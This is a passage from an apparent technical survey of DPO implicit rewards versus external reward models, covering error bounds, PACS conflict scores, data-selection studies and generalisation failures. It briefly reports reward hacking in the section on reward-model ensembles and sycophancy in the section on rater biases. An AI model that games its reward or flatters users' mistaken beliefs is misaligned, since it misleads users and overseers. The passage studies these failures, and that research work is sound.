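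*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that the error can be large in a related problem, where a learner infers a person's reward from their actions in a task. The squared error in the inferred reward parameters can exceed half the largest squared distance between any two parameter settings under consideration. This can happen with any dataset and any assumed model of human behaviour, even when the KL divergence between that model and the person's real behaviour is arbitrarily small and the observed actions are the most likely ones under the real behaviour.

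The theorem requires a continuous range of actions, and its proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset. Such a narrow change barely affects the divergence, but the learner has data only on those actions. Hong and colleagues think this construction is unlikely to arise in practice. They exclude it by assuming that the log probability of an action is strongly concave in the reward's parameters, with a curvature of at least c. The expected squared error is then at most 2/c times the average KL divergence between the real and assumed behaviour.

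This bound has the same form as 2ε/σ′(R) and the same weakness. Even the inattentive raters, who aren't adversarial, cause an error of 5.4 at a true margin of 10, because the curvature there is so small. In Hong and colleagues' experiments on simple grid tasks and a lunar-landing game, small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the reward. That is encouraging for moderate margins, but it leaves open whether the errors stay small for comparisons on which raters are almost unanimous.

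Raters can also have biases that depend on a response's content, such as preferring responses that agree with a user's mistaken belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that, with unlimited data and a correctly specified choice model, the learned reward favours agreement on average if and only if the raters' average log odds favour it. Collecting more labels from the same population therefore makes the learned reward match this bias more closely.

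To see how common the problem is, the researchers generated 64 responses endorsing a user's mistake and 64 correcting it for each prompt, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. These sets don't represent the responses a policy would normally write, because the researchers instructed a model to produce both kinds in equal numbers. But the same error would enter M whenever a policy writes both kinds. For example, if a reward model adds 0.8 to every agreeing response and half the responses agree, this alone gives M = 0.4.

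#### People who want different things

When raters have different values, it is less clear what the true reward should be. In the example of the two lease summaries, suppose that 70% of tenants mildly prefer the smoother summary B, with a margin of 1. The other 30% may need to challenge their landlord, and they prefer A, which mentions the clause, with a margin of 5. A wins 48.6% of the pooled comparisons, so a single reward model favours B by 0.06. The average of the tenants' own margins favours A by 0.8. If r* is that average, the reward model's margin has the wrong sign, and more labels will not correct it.

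Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, prove two results about a single reward model trained on many raters' pooled comparisons of action sequences. If all raters rank safe sequences above unsafe ones, the model does too, given unlimited data. Where raters disagree, the model matches one group's entire ranking once that group's share of the data passes a threshold. This threshold is one half for two possible sequences, but can be as high as 99% for a hundred if the raters disagree about sequences that are adjacent in the group's ranking. The guarantee is therefore weak for large sets of sequences, although a group's ranking may well prevail before its share reaches the threshold.

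In simulated movement tasks where the majority supplied ten times as much data as the others, Lin and Brown found that the reward model trained on the pooled data still scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, in line with the consensus. But it scored what the majority wanted above what the minority wanted.

### Averaging reward models

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a 1/√n rate for the average of n reward models. They bound the shortfall in true reward by a constant times the averaged reward's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. If the models are independent and right on average, the mean squared error falls as 1/n, so the bound falls as 1/√n.

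Models trained on the inattentive raters' choices each approach a margin of 4.6 where the true margin is 10, and the average of a thousand such models does too. In practice, averaging helps more when more of the total error comes from differences between training runs.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) compares reward-model ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared their pretraining and differed only in the random seed for reward-model training. The researchers trained policies against both kinds, on summarisation and on a dataset of helpful responses, and used a larger fine-tuned model as the judge. Separate pretraining gave policies a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

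They also looked for reward hacking, in which the judge's score falls while the training objective continues to rise. It was most prominent with single reward models and occurred in many cases with ensembles whose members shared their pretraining. It was rarest with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately, where it appeared only with the small T5-Base reward models. This suggests that shared pretraining is one source of shared error, and that changing only the seed for the final stage of training does not remove that error. The judge was also a trained model, so the experiment could have missed any errors that it shared with the ensemble.

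*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly concludes from this and other work that models trained on related data, architectures and preference signals can share errors, which optimisation may then exploit. Bias towards agreement is a plausible example, since Shapira and colleagues observed it at similar rates across reward models with different architectures. Similar rates don't prove that the models fail on the same prompts, but many of the failures would coincide if they had a common cause in the raters' choices.

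Agreement within an ensemble therefore can't give an upper bound on M. Estimating the error that the ensemble's members share requires new human labels, and even these won't reveal any bias the new raters share with the old ones.

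## Measuring disagreement between a policy and a reward model

The disagreement D is the only term in the bound that needs no human labels. Estimating it requires the policy, its reference policy, the reward model and a set of prompts.

### From sampled responses to one number

For each prompt x, the analyst samples N responses from the policy. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, and the analyst computes it under both the policy and the reference policy. The reward model supplies a score for the same response. The difference between the two rewards for response i is

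e_i = β (log π(y_i|x) − log π_ref(y_i|x)) − r̂(x, y_i).

Subtracting the average of the N differences from each one removes the prompt's arbitrary constant. The analyst squares what remains, adds up the squares and divides by N − 1. Averaging the results over all the prompts and taking the square root gives D.

Suppose the policy in the three-response lease example writes c, a, c and b in four samples. The differences are −0.31, −0.35, −0.31 and −0.50, and their mean is −0.37. The squared deviations add up to 0.025, so the estimate is √(0.025/3) = 0.09, close to the true value of 0.08. The repeated c has to stay in the calculation because removing duplicates would give every distinct response equal weight, however often the policy writes it.

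Dividing by N instead of N − 1 would make the squared estimate too small, by half with two responses per prompt and by an eighth with eight. Taking the square root for each prompt before averaging would also make the final estimate too low, by 20% at N = 2 and 3.5% at N = 8 if the differences are normally distributed. Averaging the squares first avoids most of this bias. The triangle inequality still holds for the result if the analyst combines the reward-model error over prompts in the same way.

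Two responses per prompt are enough in principle, because the estimate then reduces to half the squared difference between the implicit and external margins. If the differences are normally distributed with the same spread on every prompt, the relative standard error of D for P prompts with N responses each is about 1/√(2P(N − 1)). That is 1.2% for 500 prompts with eight responses each, and 1.6% for 2,000 prompts with two. Disagreement varies across real prompts, which is a reason to spread a fixed number of responses over more prompts.

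### Choosing β

Write ℓ for the log of the density ratio, so that h = βℓ. Then

D² = β² × (variance of ℓ) − 2β × (covariance of ℓ and r̂) + (variance of r̂).

In the example, D is 0.33 at β = 0.1, 0.08 at the training value of 0.5, and 0.49 at β = 1. D is lowest at β = 0.46, where it is 0.07, but the training value is still the right one to use.

The minimum is still useful when nobody outside the developer knows the training value. It equals

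(spread of r̂) × √(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between ℓ and r̂, and no choice of β can bring D below it. If this minimum exceeds the ceiling on the reward model's error, the policy has a reward gap whatever its β was.

Some training methods have no single β. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces ε-DPO, in which β varies from pair to pair. The method estimates how the policy's log odds of the winning response over the losing one would change if β were slightly smaller or larger. This takes little compute because the method only mixes the token scores of the current and reference policies. If the log odds increase steadily as β decreases, the pair gets a smaller β, and if they decrease, it gets a larger one. The baseline β for the next step is the average over the batch. The last baseline is a natural choice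 for computing D because it determines the optimum of the objective used in the final updates, but this choice is only a convention. Reporting D for the whole range that β covered would be sensible.

### Choosing the responses

Bounding the gap on the policy's own responses requires samples from that policy. A model run at a low temperature, which makes likely tokens more likely, is a different policy from the same model at temperature 1. The analyst should therefore use the deployed settings both to sample responses and to compute the policy's log probabilities.

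Pairs from a preference dataset are a poor substitute for random pairs from the policy, because other models have often written the responses and the pairs are rarely random draws. One dataset used in *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong et al., 2025) pairs the best and worst of five responses, as scored by a reward model. If rewards are normally distributed, the best and worst of five differ by 2.3 standard deviations on average, while two random responses differ by 1.1, so the margins in such a dataset don't estimate the spread of rewards over the policy's ordinary output.

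### Rank correlation and conflict scores

A simpler way to compare two rewards is to check whether they rank responses in the same order. Kendall's rank correlation counts the pairs among the N responses that the two rewards order the same way, subtracts the number they order differently, and divides by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

The policy and the reward model in the lease example have a rank correlation of 1. But rank correlation, like accuracy, ignores the size of the margins, so D can be large even when the orders match. Conversely, if all the rewards lie within 0.01 of each other, D is at most 0.01 even if the orders are opposite. Rank correlation therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on D.

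Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, combine rank correlation with a score for single responses, the Proxy-Policy Alignment Conflict Score (PACS). They sample responses from the base model, which is the model before reinforcement learning, and standardise both its log probabilities and the external rewards within each prompt:

PACS measures how much a policy and a reward model disagree about a response y to a prompt x. It subtracts the mean from the reward r̂ and divides by the spread, does the same for the base policy's log-probability log π_base, and takes the absolute difference between the two results:

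PACS(x, y) = | (r̂ − mean of r̂) / (spread of r̂) − (log π_base − mean of log π_base) / (spread of log π_base) |.

In the lease example, with the reference policy as the base model, the conflict scores are 1.4 for a, 1.3 for b and 4.7 for c. Response c, which has the wrong notice period, scores highest because the base model rarely writes it and the reward model gives it the highest reward. The disagreement D is small because training has moved the policy towards the reward model. A conflict score computed before training can therefore reveal a fault that D no longer reveals after training.

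But c would also have scored 4.7 if it had been the best response and the reward model had rated it correctly. Liu and colleagues call that case complementary knowledge, and they call the harmful case, where neither model can judge the response reliably, shared ignorance. The score doesn't distinguish the two cases, so they propose asking people about all the high-conflict responses.

PACS can't replace D in the bound. If we square the score and average it over a prompt's responses, we get exactly 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is now the ordinary correlation between r̂ and log π_base. Standardising removes the units, so multiplying every external reward by ten would leave PACS unchanged.

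The score also uses the base model's log probability in place of the bound's log density ratio. Liu and colleagues justify this by taking the optimal policy to be proportional to exp(r), but that formula omits β and the reference policy. A response can have a low log probability simply because it is long, whereas its implicit reward is zero until training changes its probability.

### Spending human labels on conflicts

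Liu and colleagues tested the score on two tasks, safety and helpfulness, and deliberately limited what each model knew. The policy was Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, and the reward model was the smaller Pythia-1B. For safety, they fine-tuned the policy on seven of the 19 harm categories in the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset and the reward model on eight, with one category in common. For helpfulness, they trained each model on a different 30% of the comparisons in Anthropic's helpfulness data, with a 10% overlap in prompts.

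They then sampled eight responses per prompt and kept the prompts whose rank correlation was low and whose average PACS was above a threshold. A stronger "gold" reward model labelled the selected responses in place of people. They retrained the small reward model on these labels, then trained the policy against it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The control runs used the same number of randomly chosen responses.

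The table gives the average gold reward of the final policies. Lower values are better for safety, and higher values are better for helpfulness. The last two columns compare the policy trained on high-conflict responses with the gold model.

| Task and threshold | High-conflict responses | Random responses | Final PACS | Final rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety, 1.4 | 1.59 | 2.27 | 0.0003 | 0.0019 |
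| Safety, 1.5 | 1.60 | 2.29 | 0.036 | 0.32 |
| Safety, 1.6 | −2.90 | −0.64 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Helpfulness, 1.0 | 2.33 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Helpfulness, 1.2 | 2.31 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Helpfulness, 1.5 | 3.36 | 1.03 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

Plain PPO with the original reward model did worse than every run in the table, with a gold reward of 3.92 for safety and −2.32 for helpfulness. Choosing high-conflict responses to label also beat random selection at every threshold, which is good evidence that it makes sense to label them. The gold model supplied the labels and graded the results, but choosing high-conflict responses also beat random selection when GPT-4o supplied the labels.

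Liu and colleagues also attribute better results to higher thresholds, even though these leave fewer responses to label. But the random controls improved too when the number of labels fell, by 2.93 on safety between the last two thresholds. Some of the improvement must therefore have a cause other than the choice of high-conflict responses.

On the safety task, the run with the lowest conflict did not have the best gold reward. It had a PACS of 0.0003 and scored 1.59, while the safest policy, trained on GPT-4o's labels, had a PACS of 0.35 and scored −3.53. The conflict figures are puzzling, so the gold rewards are more reliable evidence here. A PACS of 0.0003 means that the two standardised quantities almost coincide, which should normally put the rank correlation near 1, yet the reported value is 0.0019. The text also says that rank correlation falls slightly as the threshold rises, but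 the reported values with gold-model labels increase.

High-conflict labels are also poor for estimating the reward model's error M, because they come from the responses where a fault is most likely. An analyst who wants to both improve the reward model and measure its error also needs a random sample.

### Do implicit and external margins agree?

Several data selection studies compute both kinds of margin to decide which comparisons are worth training on. Deng and colleagues took external margins from a leading 8B reward model and implicit margins from a 3B Llama model trained with DPO on 2,000 random comparisons. They call the correlation between the two on UltraFeedback "notably weak", and some pairs with high implicit margins had strongly negative external ones. They saw the same pattern in their other datasets. But the implicit margins of a 1B and a 3B Llama model correlated strongly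 with each other.

A weak correlation implies a large D. If the two rewards have equal spreads and a correlation of 0.2, D is 1.26 times the spread of r̂. An untrained policy would have a smaller D, equal to the spread of r̂, because its implicit reward is zero. But the finding comes from lightly trained models on responses from existing datasets, so we can't infer from it how large D is for a finished policy on its own responses.

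To test the margins as selection rules, Deng and colleagues trained a 3B Llama model on 2,000 comparisons chosen in different ways. Their combined rule, BeeS, converts each margin to a probability p that the label is right, then combines these probabilities. With two sources, the result is p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)). Two values of 0.8 give 0.94, while 0.8 and 0.3 give 0.63, so a low margin from either source lowers a pair's rank. The table shows the percentage of the trained model's responses that GPT-4 preferred to reference responses.

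| Training comparisons | Summarisation | Helpful and harmless dialogue | UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| Largest external margins | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| BeeS | 83.25 | 90.25 | 91.68 |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.75 | 32.00 | 37.02 |
| Whole dataset | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

Each margin did worse than random selection on one task, and BeeS was the only rule that did well on all three. The advantage of combining the margins was sometimes small. An 8B Llama base model trained on 6,000 UltraFeedback comparisons reached a length-controlled win rate of 19.53% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark with BeeS and 19.33% with implicit margins alone.

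#### Selecting by the difference

If the reward model is right, the most useful pairs should be those on which the policy disagrees with it most. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, prove a version of this for a simplified policy with n possible responses, a separate parameter for each, a uniform reference policy and the best learning rate at every step. Let V be the variance of h − r when all responses count equally. One training step on a pair reduces V by the squared difference between the pair's margins under h and r, divided by 2n. The squared difference averages 2V for random pairs, so a step multiplies V by 1 − 1/n on average. The largest squared difference is at least 4V, because a standard deviation is never more than half the range, so training on that pair reduces V by at least twice as much. With 100 responses,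 halving the standard deviation of h − r takes about 138 steps with random pairs and at most 69 when each step uses the pair with the largest difference.

In practice the target r is a reward model, so as this procedure reduces D faster, the policy also learns the reward model's mistakes faster. Huang and colleagues give an example where the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 higher than the correct one, while the language model scored the correct one 5.5 higher. The signed difference is 11.7, about seven times the dataset's average, so the mislabelled pair looks exceptionally valuable.

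To fix this, they subtract the absolute implicit margin from the absolute external margin. The pair above then scores 0.7, below the average of 1.3. GPT-4 agreed with the reward model's labels more often in the top tenth of pairs under this rule than in the top tenth under the signed difference. The rule is therefore a better filter for noisy labels, but it can't serve as a measure of disagreement because it gives a score of zero to any two margins of equal size and opposite sign.

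On AlpacaEval 2.0, training on the top 40% of pairs by this rule gave a higher length-controlled win rate than training on a random 40%, by 2.5 points for a Llama model and 6.2 for a Gemma model. It also beat selection by either margin alone. With newly generated data, the benefit depended on the training method. On Arena-Hard, another conversation benchmark, a Llama model trained with DPO scored 35.4 with 10,000 selected extra pairs and 35.0 with 10,000 ordinary ones. With SimPO, a variant of DPO, the scores were 34.6 and 28.5.

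In these experiments, Huang and colleagues used SimPO's implicit reward for selection because DPO's is zero before training. SimPO's is β times the response's log probability divided by its length. Like PACS, it has no reference policy, and its difference from r̂ is not the disagreement in the bound.

#### Do implicit margins track data quality?

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite of Deng and colleagues. They keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit margins, arguing that the policy learns most from them. A DPO update weights each pair by σ(−m), where m is its implicit margin, so the weight is 0.95 at a margin of −3, 0.5 at zero and 0.05 at 3. Because Qi and colleagues rank by signed margin, pairs that the selecting model orders backwards come first.

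On four datasets, this rule beat random selection by 0.9 to 1.3 points of length-controlled win rate. Yet in Deng and colleagues' experiments, selecting the pairs with the most negative implicit margins gave the worst or nearly the worst results. The studies used different selecting models, target models and amounts of data, so we can't tell which difference explains the conflict. For example, Qi and colleagues computed margins with a policy already trained with several rounds of DPO, while Deng and colleagues used one trained on 2,000 pairs.

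Results like these support the objection that implicit margins do not track data quality. A small margin can mean that the responses are nearly equal, that the label is wrong, or that the policy has not yet learned from a good pair. Lee and colleagues raise a related complaint about β-DPO, which adjusts β to the implicit margins in each batch with the aim of following data quality. They argue that this criterion does not capture how confused the policy is about a particular pair. The objection does not affect the bound, because D only has to describe the policy. But it does mean that a large implicit margin is not evidence that people would share the policy's preference.

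### When a model agrees only with itself

Some methods do without an external reward model. In self-rewarding training, a language model judges its own responses and then trains on those judgements. *SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2024) uses implicit rewards to make the judgements. It combines the reward margins from successive versions of the policy, keeps the response pairs with large margins, and labels new responses in the same way.

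Agreement between successive versions is easy to measure. Let S be the spread of the difference between the new implicit reward and the previous one, with both measured against the same reference policy and on the same responses. By the triangle inequality,

|new reward gap − old reward gap| ≤ S.

A small S therefore means that the gap has hardly changed, but the gap could still be any size. Suppose another round of training moves the lease policy's probabilities from 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 to 0.28, 0.30 and 0.42. The two versions rank the responses identically, and S is only 0.02. On the new policy's responses, the reward gap has grown from 0.46 to 0.48, and response c, which has the wrong notice period, has become more likely. Ten such rounds could each appear consistent while the gap grew by as much as 0.2.

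Inconsistency is more informative than consistency. If S is 0.5, at least one of the two versions has a reward gap of 0.25 or more, by the same argument that applies to two external reward models. A developer can therefore treat a large S as a warning, but a small S is no reason to trust the policy.

To test their selection rule, Ko and colleagues trained TinyLlama, a 1.1B model, on UltraFeedback with each of four selection rules. They then compared its implicit rewards for the preferred responses with two external measures, GPT-4's scores and response length. Selection by implicit margin gave the strongest relationship with GPT-4's scores and the weakest with length. The comparison pools single rewards from different prompts, so each prompt's arbitrary constant adds noise, and GPT-4 also makes errors. But it can detect a policy that has learned to reward length, which comparing the policy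 with its own earlier versions could easily miss.

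## Why implicit rewards depart from external ones

A DPO policy and an external reward model can start from the same network, learn from the same comparisons and minimise the same log loss, and still give different margins to the same responses. They disagree mainly because implicit margins can grow without limit and generalise poorly to new wording, and because no real policy can represent every reward. Training the policy to copy the reward model's margins removes much of the disagreement, but the policy then copies the reward model's errors too.

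### Margins that never stop growing

When a pair has only one label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the implicit margin m grows, because its derivative, −σ(−m), is always negative. For example, if the dataset contains the lease comparison once, with A as the winner, increasing the margin in A's favor always lowers the loss on that pair.

The table follows the policy that starts with 25% on A, at β = 0.5. The last two columns give D, the policy's disagreement with the invented reward model whose margin is 0.8.

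| Implicit margin | DPO loss | Probability of B | D on the policy's responses | D on the reference policy's responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.007 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 1.82 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.000000006 | 0.0007 | 3.98 |

The true margin is 1, so the implicit margin is too large in every row below the first. On the policy's own responses, D rises at first, then falls because B disappears from the samples. An analyst who samples only from the policy could miss the growing margin, which is a good reason to compute D on the reference policy's responses as well.

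Training slows as the margin grows, since the derivative of the loss at a margin of 10 is only 0.00005, but the loss has no minimum. The final margin therefore depends on when the developer stops training. β doesn't prevent this. Cutting the odds of B against A by a factor of 1,000 takes a margin of 0.69 at β = 0.1 and 3.45 at β = 0.5, so a larger β only means that the loss has to fall further for the same change in odds.

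Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove a general version for policies with a separate parameter for each response and datasets in which no response appears in two pairs. For any β, a policy minimises the DPO loss exactly when it gives every losing response zero probability and every winning response a probability above zero, however small. A policy that writes the winning response A once in a thousand times, never writes the losing response B, and otherwise produces text that no rater has seen would therefore minimise the loss.

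One toy policy scores a response only by how often each word occurs in it. When the winner and loser have the same length, DPO moves probability from the winner towards a text that repeats the word whose count in the winner most exceeds its count in the loser. The winner's probability falls faster when the two responses are similar. Stopping early helps with similar pairs, but may leave the policy undertrained on pairs that differ more.

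Real policies share parameters across responses, so the theorem doesn't describe them exactly. Fisch and colleagues argue that the theorem is still close to practice, because datasets usually have one or a few labels per pair and policies have billions of parameters. An external reward model trained on a single label has the same unbounded loss. But the developer can clip its scores or penalise large ones before any policy trains on them, whereas in DPO the inflated margin already changes what the policy writes.

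### New wording and new subjects

Implicit rewards can also be inaccurate on responses that were not in the training data. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) gave an early report of this in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained implicit and external rewards on one of three preference datasets, then tested them on held-out comparisons from that dataset and on five other datasets. They did this with Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, using three random seeds for each run. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three models.

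| Training data | Same dataset: external | Same dataset: implicit | Other datasets: external | Other datasets: implicit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | 77.7 | 79.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 71.6 | 72.3 | 66.8 | 63.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 80.5 | 78.8 | 67.9 | 65.4 |

On familiar data, neither the implicit nor the external reward was better overall. On the other datasets, the external reward had the higher average for every combination of model and training set. The average difference was about 3 points, and the largest reported drop was 7 points. The implicit reward was also worse when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, or when only the model that wrote the responses changed.

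This difference affected how much a policy improved when trained on the labels. Lin and colleagues started with a DPO-trained Gemma-2B policy that had a length-controlled win rate of 10.09% on AlpacaEval, then trained it for two more rounds of DPO on newly sampled responses. The win rate rose to 13.86% when an external reward model labelled the responses, and to 11.13% when the policy's own implicit reward was used instead.

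#### Why a paraphrase can lose reward

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the weakness of implicit reward models to the surface tokens of a response, meaning its words and word pieces. An external reward model computes its score from the network's hidden representation of the whole response, a list of numbers that tends to reflect meaning, whereas the implicit reward adds up the log probabilities of individual tokens.

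They work out how one training step on a winner and a loser changes the reward of some new response, assuming that the hidden representations stay fixed. For the external reward, the change is proportional to

(representation of new response) · (representation of winner − representation of loser),

where the dot is an inner product, which is large when two representations point the same way. If the new response means roughly what the winner means, its reward goes up, whatever words it uses.

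For the implicit reward, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from the training response. Each term is an inner product of representations multiplied by a coefficient:

(1 if the tokens match, otherwise 0) − (probability of the new token in the training context) − (probability of the training token in the new context) + (overlap).

The overlap is the sum, over the whole vocabulary, of each token's probability in one context times its probability in the other. Suppose "landlord" and "owner" each have a probability of 0.5 in both contexts, which makes the overlap 0.5. If the winner and the new response both use "landlord", the coefficient is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. If the new response contains "owner" instead, the coefficient is −0.5. The two probabilities sum to 1, so raising one lowers the other, and a good paraphrase of the winner can lose reward.

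Razin and colleagues prove that, for single-token responses, an implicit reward trained with fixed representations ranks pairs of unseen tokens no better than chance, however long training continues. Training changes only the weights attached to the tokens in the dataset, so the margin between two unseen tokens does not change. The external reward model can still rank them correctly if the representations separate good responses from bad ones.

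In a controlled test, both kinds of reward were trained to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement to four ways of disagreeing. Both reached 100% accuracy on the original wording. On paraphrases, the external reward stayed at 100%, while the implicit reward fell to about 2%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The implicit reward almost always preferred the paraphrases that disagreed, as the negative coefficients predict.

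They then trained six models of 1B to 8B parameters on ordinary preference data, allowing the hidden representations to change. For the models trained on UltraFeedback, the wording changes were paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish, and the subject changes were to mathematics and code.

| Training data | Test | External accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
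| UltraFeedback | New wording | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | New subject | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | New subject | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The fifth row is the most striking, because the two rewards must have ordered at least 47% of those pairs differently. But in the third row the difference is ten points in the opposite direction, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. The evidence therefore supports the claim that implicit rewards are less reliable when the wording changes, but not the broader claim that they generalise worse. The size of the deficit on familiar data is also uncertain. It is 11 points here for UltraFeedback and under 2 points in the experiments by Lin and colleagues, who tuned the learning rate, β and number of passes through the data separately for DPO.

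#### Other explanations for the deficit

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can tell correct responses from incorrect ones even if its policy rarely writes correct ones. This undercuts a rival explanation, that implicit rewards depart from external ones because the same network must both judge and write good responses, which is harder than judging alone. An implicit reward can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one even if the total probability of correct responses grows by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so a policy that starts with a one-in-a-trillion chance of a correct response would still almost never write one.

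They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard. An implicit reward built on the Pythia-1B model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, compared with 98.0% for the external reward. Yet the policy that defined the implicit reward generated no valid routes.

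Unlike the external reward, the implicit reward also uses the representations of unfinished text, which may be misleading, and subtracts the reference policy's log probability. To check the first difference, the researchers trained external reward models on the representations of every token instead of only the last one. To check the second, they trained implicit rewards without a reference policy. Neither difference explained the deficit.

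### Rewards a policy cannot represent

The proof that DPO recovers the optimal policy assumes that the policy can set the probability of each response independently. Gopalan (2025), in *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, points out that a network with 7 or 13 billion weights can't do that for every possible text. The implicit rewards it can represent form a small subset of all possible rewards, and the true reward will usually lie outside that subset.

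*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) works out what DPO does in that case. With unlimited labels, DPO picks the implicit reward whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the raters' true ones, weighting each pair of responses by how often the pair appears in the dataset. These weights affect which policy DPO learns unless some implicit reward matches the true one.

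In one example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single weight θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Apart from a shared constant, its implicit rewards are then βθ, −βθ and 0. Making the first response more likely than the third always makes the second less likely than the third.

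Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. Their true margin is 1, so DPO sets βθ = 1. This fits these comparisons perfectly, but it makes the implicit margin of the first response over the second 2, while the true margin is −1. The table shows the results for β = 1.

| Policy | First (reward 2) | Second (reward 3) | Third (reward 1) | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
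| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, only first against third | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally often | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

In the second row, DPO makes the policy worse than it was before training, even though the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and the labels are unlimited. The third row uses the same raters and policy class, but the pairs are balanced and the policy improves. Gopalan and colleagues propose a variant, AuxDPO, that adds extra variables to the loss so the fit no longer depends on the policy's weights alone. In their experiments, AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

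The RLHF policy in the last row is the best policy possible with one weight, but it still has a reward gap. Its implicit rewards are about −1, 1 and 0, and their differences from the true rewards have a spread of 0.56 on the policy's own responses. A large disagreement with an excellent reward model can therefore mean that the policy class is too small, in which case further training on the same objective would not remove the disagreement.

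#### When RLHF or DPO comes out ahead

In RLHF, the reward model class, the policy model class, or both may be too small. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) considers each combination, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. It measures performance by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy class represent the optimal policy? | Result |
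| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best policy in the class, and DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimum, and RLHF can do worse |
| No | No, and both classes represent the same rewards | RLHF and DPO do equally well |
| No | No, and one class is strictly larger | Either method can do better |

The three-response example belongs in the second row of results, where online DPO, which collects fresh comparisons from the current policy during training, doesn't always help. In the fourth row, online DPO can beat both of the other methods.

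Experiments on a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters matched the table. When Shi and colleagues froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true scoring model, RLHF did better than online DPO. When they left the policy unrestricted and trained only the last layers of the reward model, online DPO did better. When they restricted both, RLHF did worse, which they attribute to an especially weak reward model. The experiments confirm that these effects can occur, but Shi and colleagues imposed the restrictions deliberately, so the results don't show which row of the table a production model belongs to.

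Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy has a more complicated function to learn than a reward model, which is a reason to expect the second row more often than the third when the two networks are of similar size. A reward model only has to score finished responses, while a policy has to choose each token in turn, and the optimal choice depends on how the reference policy would continue and what reward those continuations would earn.

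They also construct a task in which this requires more data even though both classes are large enough. The reward depends on only k of d features, but the optimal policy depends on all of them. Apart from constants and minor factors, the mean squared margin error after n comparisons is at most √(k log d / n) for the reward model and at least d/n for DPO. With d = 10,000, k = 10 and n = 100,000, these bounds are 0.03 and 0.1. But d/n falls faster as n grows, so beyond about a million comparisons the theorem no longer shows any advantage for the reward model.

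*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also contains the equality result for matching classes, and reports an experiment that seems to contradict it. According to GPT-4o, a 1.4B Pythia policy trained with DPO on summarisation beat human-written summaries 49.7% of the time. A policy trained with online DPO, using labels from a reward model of the same architecture trained on the same comparisons, beat them 56.1% of the time. The paper's explanation is that a simple reward model is easier to learn than a good policy, and that RLHF then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. The Hamiltonian-cycle result rules out this explanation for inaccurate implicit rewards, but leaves open whether the explanation accounts for the difference in policy quality.

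#### A result that favours DPO

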